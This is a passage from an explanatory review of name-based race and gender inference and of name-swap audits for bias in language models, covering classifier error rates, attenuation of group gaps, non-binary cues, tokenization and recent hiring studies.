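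For race, overall accuracy ranged from 47 to 86 percent depending on the tool. By their summary, the tools misclassified Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African respondents between 55 and 80 percent of the time, but White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese respondents less than 10 percent of the time. Gautam and colleagues cite the same study but give 55 to 75 percent for the first three groups. The tools probably misclassify these three groups for different reasons. Black and White Americans share surnames, Filipino and Hispanic Americans share surnames, and most tools lack a Middle Eastern category.

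Among Black respondents from highly educated families, the error rate was 80 percent. Their parents may have chosen first names that White parents also used, which would give the software almost no information about their race. If so, a test built from distinctively Black names would be least informative about Black people with the most educated parents.

The most popular gender-inference tool, genderize.io, was wrong about only 4.6 percent of respondents overall, but it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, Chinese women 43 percent of the time, and non-binary respondents every time. The error rate for Chinese women is high because Chinese names lose information about gender when they are written in the Roman alphabet. Chinese characters often suggest a gender, but many share a Roman spelling, which usually omits the tone as well. "Wei", for example, can stand for a character meaning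 "great", which is typical of men's names, or for one that names a flower and is typical of women's.

Pipal and colleagues measured this loss using 10,000 romanized Chinese given names whose bearers' genders they knew from Chinese shareholder records. A tool that always chose the more common gender for each name would correctly classify an average of 79.7 percent of each name's bearers. No tool that uses only the spelling could do better on these names. The limit for Chinese people in general is higher, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous names in the sample.

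Lockhart and colleagues suspect that race tools are also nearing this kind of limit. They surveyed authors of English-language articles, mostly in the United States, so the exact error rates may not hold for other populations. But the explanation doesn't depend on who answered the survey, and later evidence supports it.

### Leaving out the unclear names

Researchers often try to avoid errors by using only names that clear a confidence threshold, such as surnames with at least 70 percent of bearers in one group. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski et al., 2022) shows that this makes the results less accurate for groups that share names with other groups, because some groups' typical names reach the threshold far more easily than others'.

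Three surnames from the 2000 census illustrate how a 70 percent threshold can hide Black Americans. All 2.4 million Smiths count as White, including more than 500,000 who were Black. The 1.5 million people named Williams drop out because neither Black nor White people make up 70 percent of them. Only the 163,000 Washingtons count as Black. About 1.4 million Black Americans had one of these three surnames, so the threshold misses almost nine tenths of them. According to Pipal and colleagues, another 2022 study by Kozlowski's group found an undercount of about 19 percent for Black people and an overcount of 16 percent for White people in practice.

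First-name lists can add their own bias. Kozlowski and colleagues took first names by race from mortgage applications, which over-represent White and Asian people and under-represent Black and Hispanic people. They reweighted the counts to match the census, which corrects the groups' proportions but cannot add the names of people who never applied for a mortgage.

Thresholds do similar damage to estimates of gender. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026) found that they disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries.

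A language model can apply its own threshold by declining to answer. In the North Carolina test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly classified 89.3 percent of the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters it labeled, the best rate of any tool, but it labeled only half of the voters in those groups. It refused outright for about 21 percent of all voters and answered "Unknown" for 29 percent. It labeled 82 percent of Hispanic voters but 25 percent of Black voters. Pyethnicity, an older neural network trained on voter files, was right for 90.0 percent of the voters Haiku had labeled, so most of Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping the hard names.

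The tools also failed on the same people. When pyethnicity was wrong about a voter, the language models that offered a label were right only 11 to 21 percent of the time. The best combination of a model's answer with BISG, the estimate from surname and address, was only one percentage point more accurate than pyethnicity alone. All three language models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones may recognize more rare names, but no model can recover demographic information that a name like "Williams" does not contain.

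### Why mixing groups pulls differences toward zero

Errors about individuals would matter less if they evened out in the averages, but they usually don't. Suppose a tool sorts people into two groups, A and B, whose true averages on some outcome are μ_A and μ_B. A fraction *a* of the people it labels A really belong to B, and a fraction *b* of those it labels B belong to A. If the mislabeled people are typical of their own group, the averages a researcher measures are mixtures:

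$$\hat{\mu}_A = (1-a)\,\mu_A + a\,\mu_B \qquad \hat{\mu}_B = (1-b)\,\mu_B + b\,\mu_A$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the measured gap:

$$\hat{\mu}_A - \hat{\mu}_B = (1 - a - b)(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Labeling errors bring the two groups' measured results closer together. With error rates of 20 and 10 percent, the measured gap is 0.7 times the true gap, so a true gap of 10 points appeared as 7 in the earlier example. If the error rates *a* and *b* add up to 1, the labels contain no information about the group and the measured gap disappears.

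Pipal and colleagues could check this against real outcomes because North Carolina's voter file records both race and party. In their sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. They then recalculated the gap using each tool's guesses about race instead of the voters' own answers.

| Tool | Voters labeled | Correct among those labeled | Measured party gap (true gap: 52.9 points) |
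|---|---|---|---|
| Census surnames only | 99.9% | 63.5% | 19.5 |
| Census surnames and neighborhood | 99.6% | 74.1% | 28.9 |
| Pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 27.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 18.5 |

Every tool understated the gap, by between 36 percent (Haiku) and 65 percent (Qwen). The surname-only row illustrates the formula. The tool labeled 82 percent of Black voters White, so its "White" group contained about 4,800 White voters and 4,100 Black ones. Its "Black" group contained about 830 Black voters and 115 White ones. So *a* is 46 percent and *b* is 12 percent, and the formula predicts a gap of about 22 points. The measured gap was a little smaller, presumably because the sample also included Hispanic, Asian and other voters. The sample had equal numbers of Black and White voters by design,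 so these proportions would differ in the whole electorate, but reweighting the sample to match the electorate did not change the researchers' conclusions.

Using probabilities instead of firm labels made the estimates less accurate here. Counting a voter as 40 percent Black and 60 percent White still mixes the groups, and such estimates missed 58 to 81 percent of the gap. The main version of a newer method, BIRDiE, came within 3 points of the truth. It estimates race and party together, so a voter's party helps indicate the voter's race.

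The measured gap between groups usually shrinks, but it can also grow. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but with Haiku's labels the difference was 10.3 years. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were about five years older than Black voters in general, perhaps because distinctively Black first names are more common among younger people. The formula fails in this case because the voters Haiku did label Black were unusually young for their group.

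### From guessing people's groups to probing models

Some of this carries over to tests of AI systems. If neither census tables nor language models can link a name to a group, the name is probably a poor cue, and a model's equal treatment of it is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. The arithmetic of mixing also applies, with perceived group in place of actual group. Tamkin and colleagues' raters recognized 58 percent of the Black names and all of the White ones. If a model perceived the names as the raters did, took the other 42 percent for White names and penalized perceived Black applicants by 10 points, the test would measure a penalty of 5.8 points. A small difference between groups of names can therefore mean a small bias or an unclear set of names.

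The error rates do not carry over to probes, because a probe depends on the model's associations. Gautam and colleagues similarly distinguish between identity and perception, and argue that some names may be a more valid measure of perception than of identity. Base rates also matter less in a probe than in guessing, since a tester can give an invented applicant a rarer Filipino name than Santos, or write that she grew up in Manila.

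A model can associate names with race even when it declines to guess. Pipal and colleagues tested Haiku on the names of the same 200 voters with different prompts. It labeled half of them when asked plainly, 82 percent when told that the answers were for research, and 1 percent when asked about "ethnic or cultural background". Haiku was less accurate when it answered more often, so many of the extra answers were weak guesses, but it evidently had associations that it did not always state. Those associations could still affect how it scores a résumé.

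BIRDiE doesn't transfer either, because it assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, the outcome doesn't depend on the name. That assumption is reasonable for party registration, and Pipal and colleagues found no sign that Black-looking surnames predicted party within either race. But when the outcome is a model's decision about a named applicant, the assumption rules out the effect the tester is looking for.

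## Can names reveal bias against non-binary people?

Names are a poor way to test for bias against non-binary people. Few if any common first names suggest a non-binary person more strongly than a man or a woman, and testers can't use US records to find the exceptions. Researchers have learned more by giving a model the person's pronouns or gender and using the name only as filler.

### What the records leave out

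The Social Security baby-name files list each child's sex at birth as male or female and don't show which children grew up to be non-binary. They also miss names that people choose later in life, because they count the names parents gave their newborns. Someone registered as Emily in 1998 who now goes by Rowan is still counted as an Emily in that year's file.

The 2020 census table of first names covers adults under whatever name their household put on the form, so it probably includes many chosen names. But the U.S. Census Bureau counted the names by sex as either male or female, so every non-binary person in the table is counted as one or the other. Software trained on such data can only classify people as male or female, which is why every tool in Lockhart and colleagues' survey misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

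Swinger and colleagues had the same problem in 2019. The only gender measure they could report for a cluster of first names was the share of girls at birth. A share near one half doesn't mean the names are gender-neutral. The cluster around Miguel and Violeta was 56 percent female because it mixed men's names with women's names.

### Why a gender-neutral name is not a non-binary name

Using gender-neutral names doesn't make up for the lack of a column for non-binary people. Harley, Emerson and Quinn are among the 1,000 most common first names in the 2020 census, and the U.S. Census Bureau describes all three as close to a 50/50 split between males and females. An even split means that the name is almost no help in guessing whether its bearer is a man or a woman, not that the bearer is likely to be non-binary.

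The reason is the base rate, the share of non-binary people in the whole population. Suppose that this share is 1 percent, and that a name is ten times as common among non-binary people as among everyone else. If the name's frequency among everyone else is k, then by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{non-binary} \mid \text{name}) = \frac{0.01 \times 10k}{0.01 \times 10k + 0.99 \times k} = \frac{0.10}{1.09} \approx 9\%$$

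About ten in eleven people with the name are therefore men or women, even though the name is far more popular among non-binary people.

The best evidence for neutral names comes from a 2019 study by Obasi and colleagues, which Gautam and colleagues cite. Of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their name, 50 percent chose a gender-neutral one. That is probably a much larger share than in the general population, but it only shows how common neutral names are within the group, and a tester needs to know how much more common they are there than among everyone else. If 50 percent of non-binary people and 5 percent of everyone else had neutral names (both figures invented), such names would be ten times as common among non-binary people, and the answer would again be 9 percent.

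Probably less than half of the whole group has a neutral name, because the figure leaves out everyone who kept the name their parents chose. The figure also covers "gender-nonconforming" people, a broader term than "non-binary". A list of neutral names would miss the other half of the name-changers, who picked names that aren't neutral.

A test using gender-neutral names would therefore miss most of any bias against non-binary people. If a model treated each name as having a 9 percent chance of belonging to a non-binary applicant, a 10-point penalty against non-binary applicants would appear as only 0.9 points.

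A rarer name could be a better cue. If a name were 200 times as common among non-binary people as among other people, about two thirds of its bearers would be non-binary. But such a name would probably be new or unusual, with too few bearers to appear on the census list, and testers would have no public file to identify such names.

### Do people and models recognize non-binary names?

Tamkin and colleagues included non-binary applicants as well as men and women in their test of Claude 2, and tried to find names that would suggest each gender. They asked a language model for ten first names for each combination of race and gender, and one of the non-binary names it produced was Ocean. Their raters judged the race and gender that each name suggested.

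| Intended gender | Raters' answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Male and female | about 90–100% |
| Non-binary | 39% |
| All names | 76% |

There were 198 ratings in all, so only about 66 would have been for non-binary names. With so few, 39 percent is hard to distinguish from the 33 percent that raters would get by guessing among three genders. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that names such as Ocean are ambiguous and may be unfamiliar to people.

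Claude 2 nevertheless favored non-binary applicants over men, and the effect was larger when the prompt stated the gender than when it used a name. The smaller effect with names could mean that the names were weak cues, or that they weren't cues at all and the model responded only to pronouns. The instructions for writing the name versions also specified the applicant's pronouns, so the model had more information than the raters, who judged by the name alone.

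The pronoun "they" is an uncertain cue that someone is non-binary, because English speakers also use it for anyone whose gender they don't know. For example, Tamkin and colleagues' template for a bail decision uses "they" for a defendant whose gender is a blank to be filled in.

*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can identify gender-neutral names. The paper labels a name neutral in a given year if girls and boys each made up at least 10 percent of the babies given it, so a name with three boys for every girl counts as neutral. The label can change over time. Victory was a boys' name in 1933, a girls' name in 2000 and a neutral name in 2016.

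Researchers drew equal numbers of male, female and neutral names from US birth records for 1914 to 2022 and asked five models to label each one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Male names | Female names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 |
| Llama 3 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 13.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 64.6 | 85.8 | 53.3 |
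| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.7 | 30.0 |

Llama 2's score on neutral names means little, because the model labeled almost every name neutral. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 made the opposite mistake and usually assigned neutral names a gender. A tester who gave either model a résumé with a "neutral" name would often be testing how it treats a man or a woman. Adding the year of birth, which should have helped, lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on neutral names from 30 to 7 percent. The task is feasible, since the much smaller BERT got 90.6 percent of the neutral names right after training on part of the same data.

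These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even a perfect score would reveal little about bias against non-binary people, although You and colleagues sometimes refer to "neutral" as a non-binary label. A model can correctly classify Quinn as a neutral name and still treat non-binary people badly.

Swinger and colleagues doubted the reach of their clustering study, but some of the significant associations their algorithm found involved terms for transgender people, including a slur. Crowd workers judged these associations consistent with common stereotypes. However, the algorithm links words to clusters of names, and no cluster represented transgender people. If a slur for transgender people is close to a cluster of women's names, that is evidence of how the embedding represents those names, but much weaker evidence of how it represents transgender people, many of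 whom are men or women rather than non-binary.

### The same name with different pronouns

A tester can avoid having to find non-binary names by keeping the name constant and changing the pronouns. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) did this with 25 gender-neutral names, including Jordan, Casey and Harley. They put each name on the same 120 résumés, followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". In separate requests, they asked the models to rate the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decide whether to hire, and propose a salary.

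A model's associations with Harley are the same in all three versions, so a consistent difference between them must come from the pronouns. The choice of names also matters less as a result. The researchers pooled baby names since 1910, dropped any whose male and female shares differed by more than 50 percentage points, and kept the 25 most used. The list therefore includes Leslie, which was mostly a boys' name in the 1910s and mostly a girls' name by the 1980s.

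The models generally rated they/them candidates highest for qualifications. The researchers compared each pair of pronouns 28 times, using seven models and four versions of the prompt. Ratings for they/them and he/him candidates differed significantly in 21 comparisons, but ratings for they/them and she/her candidates differed significantly in only one, about what chance would produce. So the models fairly reliably rated non-binary candidates differently from men, but not from women.

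Hiring decisions showed no consistent pattern between they/them and he/him, and the direction of the pay gap varied by model. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B offered men more than non-binary candidates, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B offered men less. The widest gap was in Llama 2 7B, where the share of offers above the average was almost 16 percentage points higher for men. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood what "they/them" means on a résumé. This is quite possible, since the work began as a 2024 master's thesis and used models from 2023 and early 2024.

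Some later models handle pronouns much better. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gave five models a sentence declaring someone's pronouns, then a sentence with a gap to fill. GPT-4o used the right form of "they" 98.2 percent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.0 percent, but it did equally badly with "he" and reached 99.7 percent for "they" once the prompt included examples. Its low score therefore reflected difficulty with the task rather than bias against non-binary people.

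Tang and colleagues also tested what happens when a name and a pronoun conflict. They wrote short descriptions of people using "they" or one of eight neopronouns (newly coined pronouns such as "xe"). The models had to judge from the pronouns whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. The table shows the percentage of answers that were "non-binary".

| Model | With a male name | With a female name | With a neutral name |
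|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.3 | 97.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.6 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 65.7 | 97.7 | 100 |

In three of the five models, a man's name often outweighed the pronoun. This almost never happened with neutral names, so they are well suited to pronoun tests even though they are poor cues on their own. Other combinations of name and pronoun could still mislead the stronger models. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7 percent of the time when a woman's name came with "he".

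This test's published figures combine "they" with the neopronouns, so readers can't tell how often a name outweighs "they", by far the most widely used of these pronouns. The test also treats each pronoun as proof of a gender. It accepts only "female" as the correct answer for "she", although some non-binary people use "she" or "he".

A model that recognizes someone as non-binary may still treat that person unfairly, and audits of newer models don't always include non-binary people. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. They used 12 pairs of names chosen for how clearly the names signal gender. All five models favored women, and an instruction to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference. Because the study compared only men's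 and women's names, it could not detect bias for or against non-binary applicants.

### Stating the person's gender

The most direct method is to tell the model that the person is non-binary. *I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) did this on a large scale with TANGO, a set of prompts based on text from the Nonbinary Wiki, which covers transgender and non-binary people. TANGO has two parts, one for pronouns and one for statements of gender.

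The first part consists of 2,880 sentence openings for a model to continue. Each one refers to a person by a particular pronoun, and the score depends on whether the first pronoun in the continuation matches. Human raters checked a sample of the output and found that GPT-2 used the right pronoun 82 percent of the time for "he" and "she", 46 percent for "they" and 10 percent for neopronouns. In early 2023, ChatGPT scored 96, 95 and 74 percent for the same three groups.

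The older models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, were less likely to keep using "they" for someone when the prompt used a gender-neutral name than when it used a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra", although the difference was only about a percentage point for one of the three. This is probably because texts that mention people by name usually go on to call them "he" or "she".

The second part has about 1.4 million prompts that state someone's gender, such as "Sam is transgender" or "Jesse has also used the label genderqueer". They combine 1,520 names with 52 genders and 18 phrasings. Ovalle and colleagues call the names "nonbinary names", but they took them from the wiki's list of gender-neutral names. The label doesn't affect comparisons between genders, because every name appears with every gender. On average, the continuations were most toxic and stigmatizing when the prompt stated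 a transgender or non-binary identity.

Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) later repeated this part on 16 small open models in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*. They had the models continue 90,000 of the prompts and used a classifier to label each text's portrayal of the person as positive, neutral or negative. Every model wrote negative texts more often about transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than about people the prompt called men or women. The gap ranged from 3.9 to 15.5 percentage points.

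Training that aimed to make the models helpful and harmless often widened the gap. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then use direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers where people have marked the better one. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was 3.9 points before this training and 13.1 points after both stages. Direct preference optimization alone narrowed the gap in three of the four base models, though only slightly in one.

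In one of the study's examples, the model continued a sentence about a proudly bigender person by describing their fear of being fired if the bosses found out. This negative portrayal could be read as a sympathetic account of prejudice. But the untrained model had continued the same prompt with a neutral story, and the 2025 team regards the shift toward tragedy as a harm in itself. Their case is stronger for another common change, in which neutral stories became sexual, because a realistic picture of discrimination wouldn't explain it.

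Tests that compare only men and women would have missed all of this. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the published bias tests for 15 leading families of chatbots and found that the tests covered bias between men and women but included little about anyone else. One exception was Tamkin and colleagues' set of decisions, which has a single non-binary category.

The three kinds of cue measure different things, and each leaves some non-binary people out.

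| Cue | What a difference in treatment would show | Who remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| A name alone, such as Ocean | A reaction to the name, for whatever reason | Non-binary people with other names |
| A neutral name with "they/them" | A reaction to the pronouns | Those who use other pronouns or don't state them |
| A statement such as "is non-binary" | A reaction to someone openly non-binary | Those who haven't disclosed their gender |

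An explicit statement that an applicant is non-binary gives the clearest answer, but few real résumés contain one. A bias that appears only after such a statement would affect fewer applicants than one triggered by a pair of pronouns alone.

### Would a list of non-binary names be a stereotype?

A tester could still draw up a list of names like Ocean and use it as others have used Lakisha and Jamal. Gautam and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning in general. They accept studying what a model associates with a name, but consider it only "marginally acceptable" to treat invented people's names as a sign of their gender, because doing so reinforces popular assumptions about names and identity. They also note that systems that infer gender from names can count transgender people only if they conform to those assumptions. By the same logic, a list built around Ocean would leave out non-binary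 people called Michael or Emily.

The objection is stronger here than for names that signal race. Nobody has records for non-binary people comparable to the birth certificates that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. Tamkin and colleagues' list came from a language model, so it presumably reflects how other people write about non-binary people, and most of their raters didn't associate the names with non-binary people.

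Such a list can still be useful. If a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants called Ocean, they lose out whatever their gender, and its developer should want to know. But it would be a mistake to report the result as a measure of how the model treats non-binary people.

Asking non-binary people for their own names would produce a more accurate list than asking a language model. Most people with those names would still be men and women, though, because so few people are non-binary. Publishing the list could also cause harm outside the test. Gautam and colleagues warn that sorting people by name can endanger members of persecuted groups, and someone could use the list to guess who is non-binary. For a name ten times as common among non-binary people as among everyone else, about ten of every eleven guesses would be wrong.

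## When a model treats two names differently, is it responding to the group?

A model that treats two names differently may be responding to something other than the group. When a tester swaps Emily for Lakisha and the output changes, the name caused the change, but the two names differ in more than the race they suggest. Emily appears far more often in the text that models learn from, and a model may store it as a single unit but split Lakisha into pieces. Each name also suggests a social class, an age and sometimes a nationality, and the model could be reacting to any of these.

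If a hiring model marks down applicants called Lakisha only because the name is rare, Black applicants still lose out on average, because they more often have rare first names. But the model would not penalize a Black applicant called Grace, and it might penalize a White applicant called Merrilee. Removing racial stereotypes from the model would not address the cause, which is its response to rare names.

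### Rare names and word pieces

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Frequent words usually get their own piece, while rare words are split into several. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of a tokenizer that may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The model then has a learned vector for "Emily" but represents "Emilee" by combining the vectors of pieces that also occur in other words.

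An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of splitting a name into pieces from the effects of race and gender. Among 5,748 first names from US voter files, they found that BERT's tokenizer kept White names and men's names whole much more often than others. They then chose up to 30 names for each combination of race, gender and number of pieces, 686 in all. Using the *SODAPOP* method described earlier, they measured how often BERT picked the wrong answers containing each of 736 words when a given name was in the scene.

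To compare two sets of names, the researchers averaged the records of three names from each set and checked how many names were closer to their own set's average. In nearly every comparison, close to 100 percent were, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. BERT's errors perfectly separated Black women's names from White women's names even when every name was a single piece, so splitting can't explain the whole racial difference. Race can't explain everything either, because the errors also separated Black women's names in one piece from those in three. RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other models of that period, showed similar but weaker patterns.

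Separating two sets of names doesn't show that the model treats either one worse. An and Rudinger also didn't sort the names by frequency, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to rarity.

Tokenizers still split some groups' names more often than others. Nayeem and Rafiei ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter file through twelve tokenizers used by recent models. Only 4,052 names stayed whole, as single tokens, in all twelve. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2 percent of White names, 46.4 percent of Asian names and 17.6 percent of Black names stayed whole in at least one tokenizer. The share was highest for White men's names, at 64.8 percent, and lowest for Black women's names, at 12.1 percent.

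Suppose a model's tokenizer kept 47.2% of White names and 17.6% of Black names whole, and the model scored every whole name 5 points above every split one, regardless of race. White names would then average about 1.5 points more than Black names (5 × (0.472 − 0.176)), and a tester would report a racial gap.

Frequency and length in letters explain only part of the difference. With both held constant, the odds that a tokenizer kept a Black name whole were 0.42 times those for a White name. But the frequencies came from Florida voters, not from the text used to build the tokenizers. A name that is common in books and news but rare among Florida voters would count as rare, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

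Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether splitting a name into pieces affects what a model does. They matched 200 whole names with 200 split names of the same race, gender, frequency and length. They put the names into prompts about fellowships, jobs, medical cases and loans, then measured the probabilities that three small models assigned to various adjectives partway through their processing. On average, whole names shifted 2 to 3 percentage points of probability toward words such as "excellent" for a fellowship or "worried" for a patient. The effect was clear in Qwen, tiny in Llama and mixed in Ministral. The hiring effect had reversed by the models' final output.

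Splitting names into pieces is associated with a difference inside these models, but there is little evidence that it consistently helps or harms applicants. Nayeem and Rafiei don't treat splitting as a proven cause, because they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the training text. In the fill-in-the-blank test by Bhetwal and colleagues, a name's popularity visibly affected whether the models chose it, but the number of pieces did not.

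### Class, age and nationality

Class is harder to separate from race. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked models what the test names suggested. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their impressions of social class varied with race. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar link in older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a Black person as lower-class in 12 percent of its answers and a White person in 4 percent, and it gave upper-class answers more often for Asian names than for other groups'.

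The choice of names can add to the problem. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) takes first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and sorts them by how educated the mothers who chose them were, compared with other mothers of the same race. Eleven of the 18 names for one race fall in the top quarter, compared with none of the 14 for the other. The 14 are presumably the Black names, so the list would compare White names from families that were unusually educated for their race with Black names from families that were more typical of theirs.

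Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Real applicants called Lakisha face all the assumptions people make from the name, including those about class, so the test measures fairly well how people with that name are treated. It can't show whether the model would treat a Black applicant from a wealthy family the same way. Testers can sometimes vary class separately. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of chatbot users in Chile, used both men's and women's names, with first names and surnames typical of either high or low status. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model that links a surname with an elite university has shown only an association with status, not a biased decision.

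Lists meant to represent the same group can differ in the age and nationality their names suggest. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) takes 50 names for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender from each of three published sources. The Black women's names from Tzioumis include Bessie, Ernestine and Minnie, while those from Rosenman and colleagues include Jabria, Taniyah and Tkeyah. Most readers would guess that the women in the first list were born two or three generations before those in the second. The Black men's names from Rosenman include Mamadou and Ibrahima, which are typically West African, and the White men's names from Tzioumis include Shlomo, Stavros and Bjorn. Elder and Hayes's list of Black women's names includes Leticia, Mayra and Noemi, which many Americans would probably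 take for Hispanic names.

### Do different cues lead to the same conclusion?

Tonneau and colleagues used these lists to check whether it matters how a tester signals race. They started with 501 questions that a chatbot user might ask, about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. All were questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender. By varying the wording and details, they produced 14,440 questions, then added four kinds of cue for a Black or White user:

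- a note in the chatbot's memory that gives the user's first name
- a rewrite of the question in African American Vernacular English, with the original standard English as the White version
- earlier chatbot conversations by real Black or White Americans, from two datasets
- a note that states the user's race, gender or both

With every combination, this came to 14.8 million prompts. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

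For each question, they subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with the cue. They then measured how closely these changes matched between cues using the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

| Cues compared | Average correlation (*r*) |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
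| Same race, names and explicit statements | 0.84 |
| Same race, conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black names and White names | 0.99 |
| Explicitly Black and explicitly White users | 0.89 |

Results from the three name lists correlated at 0.99, even though the lists had few names in common. This shows that name tests are reliable, meaning that a tester who switched to another list would get nearly the same pattern of answers. It doesn't show that the pattern reflects race, which the tests need to be valid, because changes for Black names matched changes for White names just as closely.

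Write *n*(*q*) for the effect that adding any name at all has on question *q*, and *e*(*q*) for the additional effect of the group *g* that the name suggests. The total change is:

$$d_g(q) = n(q) + e_g(q)$$

If *n* varies much more from question to question than *e* does, any two sets of names will have a correlation close to 1, whatever groups they represent. For example, adding a Black name might change the recommended salary by \$600, \$100 and −\$300 on three questions. If White names always get \$100 more, their changes are \$700, \$200 and −\$200. The two sets of changes have a correlation of exactly 1, although the model favors White names every time. The high correlations are therefore not evidence that the names measured race or that the models treated the races equally.

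Tonneau and colleagues looked for bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. They tested three models on three tasks. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue favored Black users and another favored White users, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. The gender results also reversed between cues in eight of nine combinations. Most gaps were small. The ratios for GPT-5.2's salary advice ranged from 0.999 to 1.018, and the widest gap in any combination was about 8 percent.

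The same study also provides some support for name tests. Tonneau and colleagues compared the conclusion from each cue with the most common conclusion across all cues in the same combination. Conclusions from a single cue differed from the most common one 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender, but those from names rarely differed for race and never did for gender. Conclusions from dialect differed in six of the nine race combinations, and those from earlier conversations differed in five.

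This is somewhat reassuring, but name lists supplied three of the seven or eight results in each vote, so the majority they were compared with partly reflected their own results. The majority could also be wrong. But a disagreement between names and dialect is not necessarily evidence against names, because rewriting a question in dialect changes its style as well as the user's apparent race, whereas adding a name leaves the question intact.

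### Did the models notice the names?

A name can reveal racial bias only if the model associates it with a race. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
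| Names from Rosenman | 35.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Names from Tzioumis | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Names from Elder and Hayes | 8.6% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversations | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

The three lists produced almost identical patterns of advice, even though GPT-5.2 recognized one list about four times as often as another. This fits the idea that the shared pattern had little to do with race.

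The models' guesses about a user's race also predicted their answers better than the race a cue was meant to suggest. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the recommendation was \$1,239 higher when the model guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, while a cue meant to suggest a Black user added only \$238. The link between guesses and salaries is a correlation across all the cues, so it doesn't prove that the guess caused the higher figure.

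The recognition rates probably understate what the models associate with names. The models in *AgentFairBench* identified race almost perfectly, but they were given a surname as well as a first name and were asked about the name itself. Tonneau's test put a first name in a note above an unrelated question. A model's stated guess is also an imperfect measure of its associations. OLMo never guessed that a dialect speaker was Black, yet its advice changed more with dialect than the other two models' advice did. It may have been reacting only to unfamiliar wording.

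### Hiring tests since 2023

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) compared fourteen models using pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black full name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model gave yes-or-no decisions on phone interviews for 24,024 pairs, matched to about 6,000 real US job postings. The table shows OpenAI's small commercial models and the other models released in 2026. A positive gap means the model favored White names.

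| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 5.6% |
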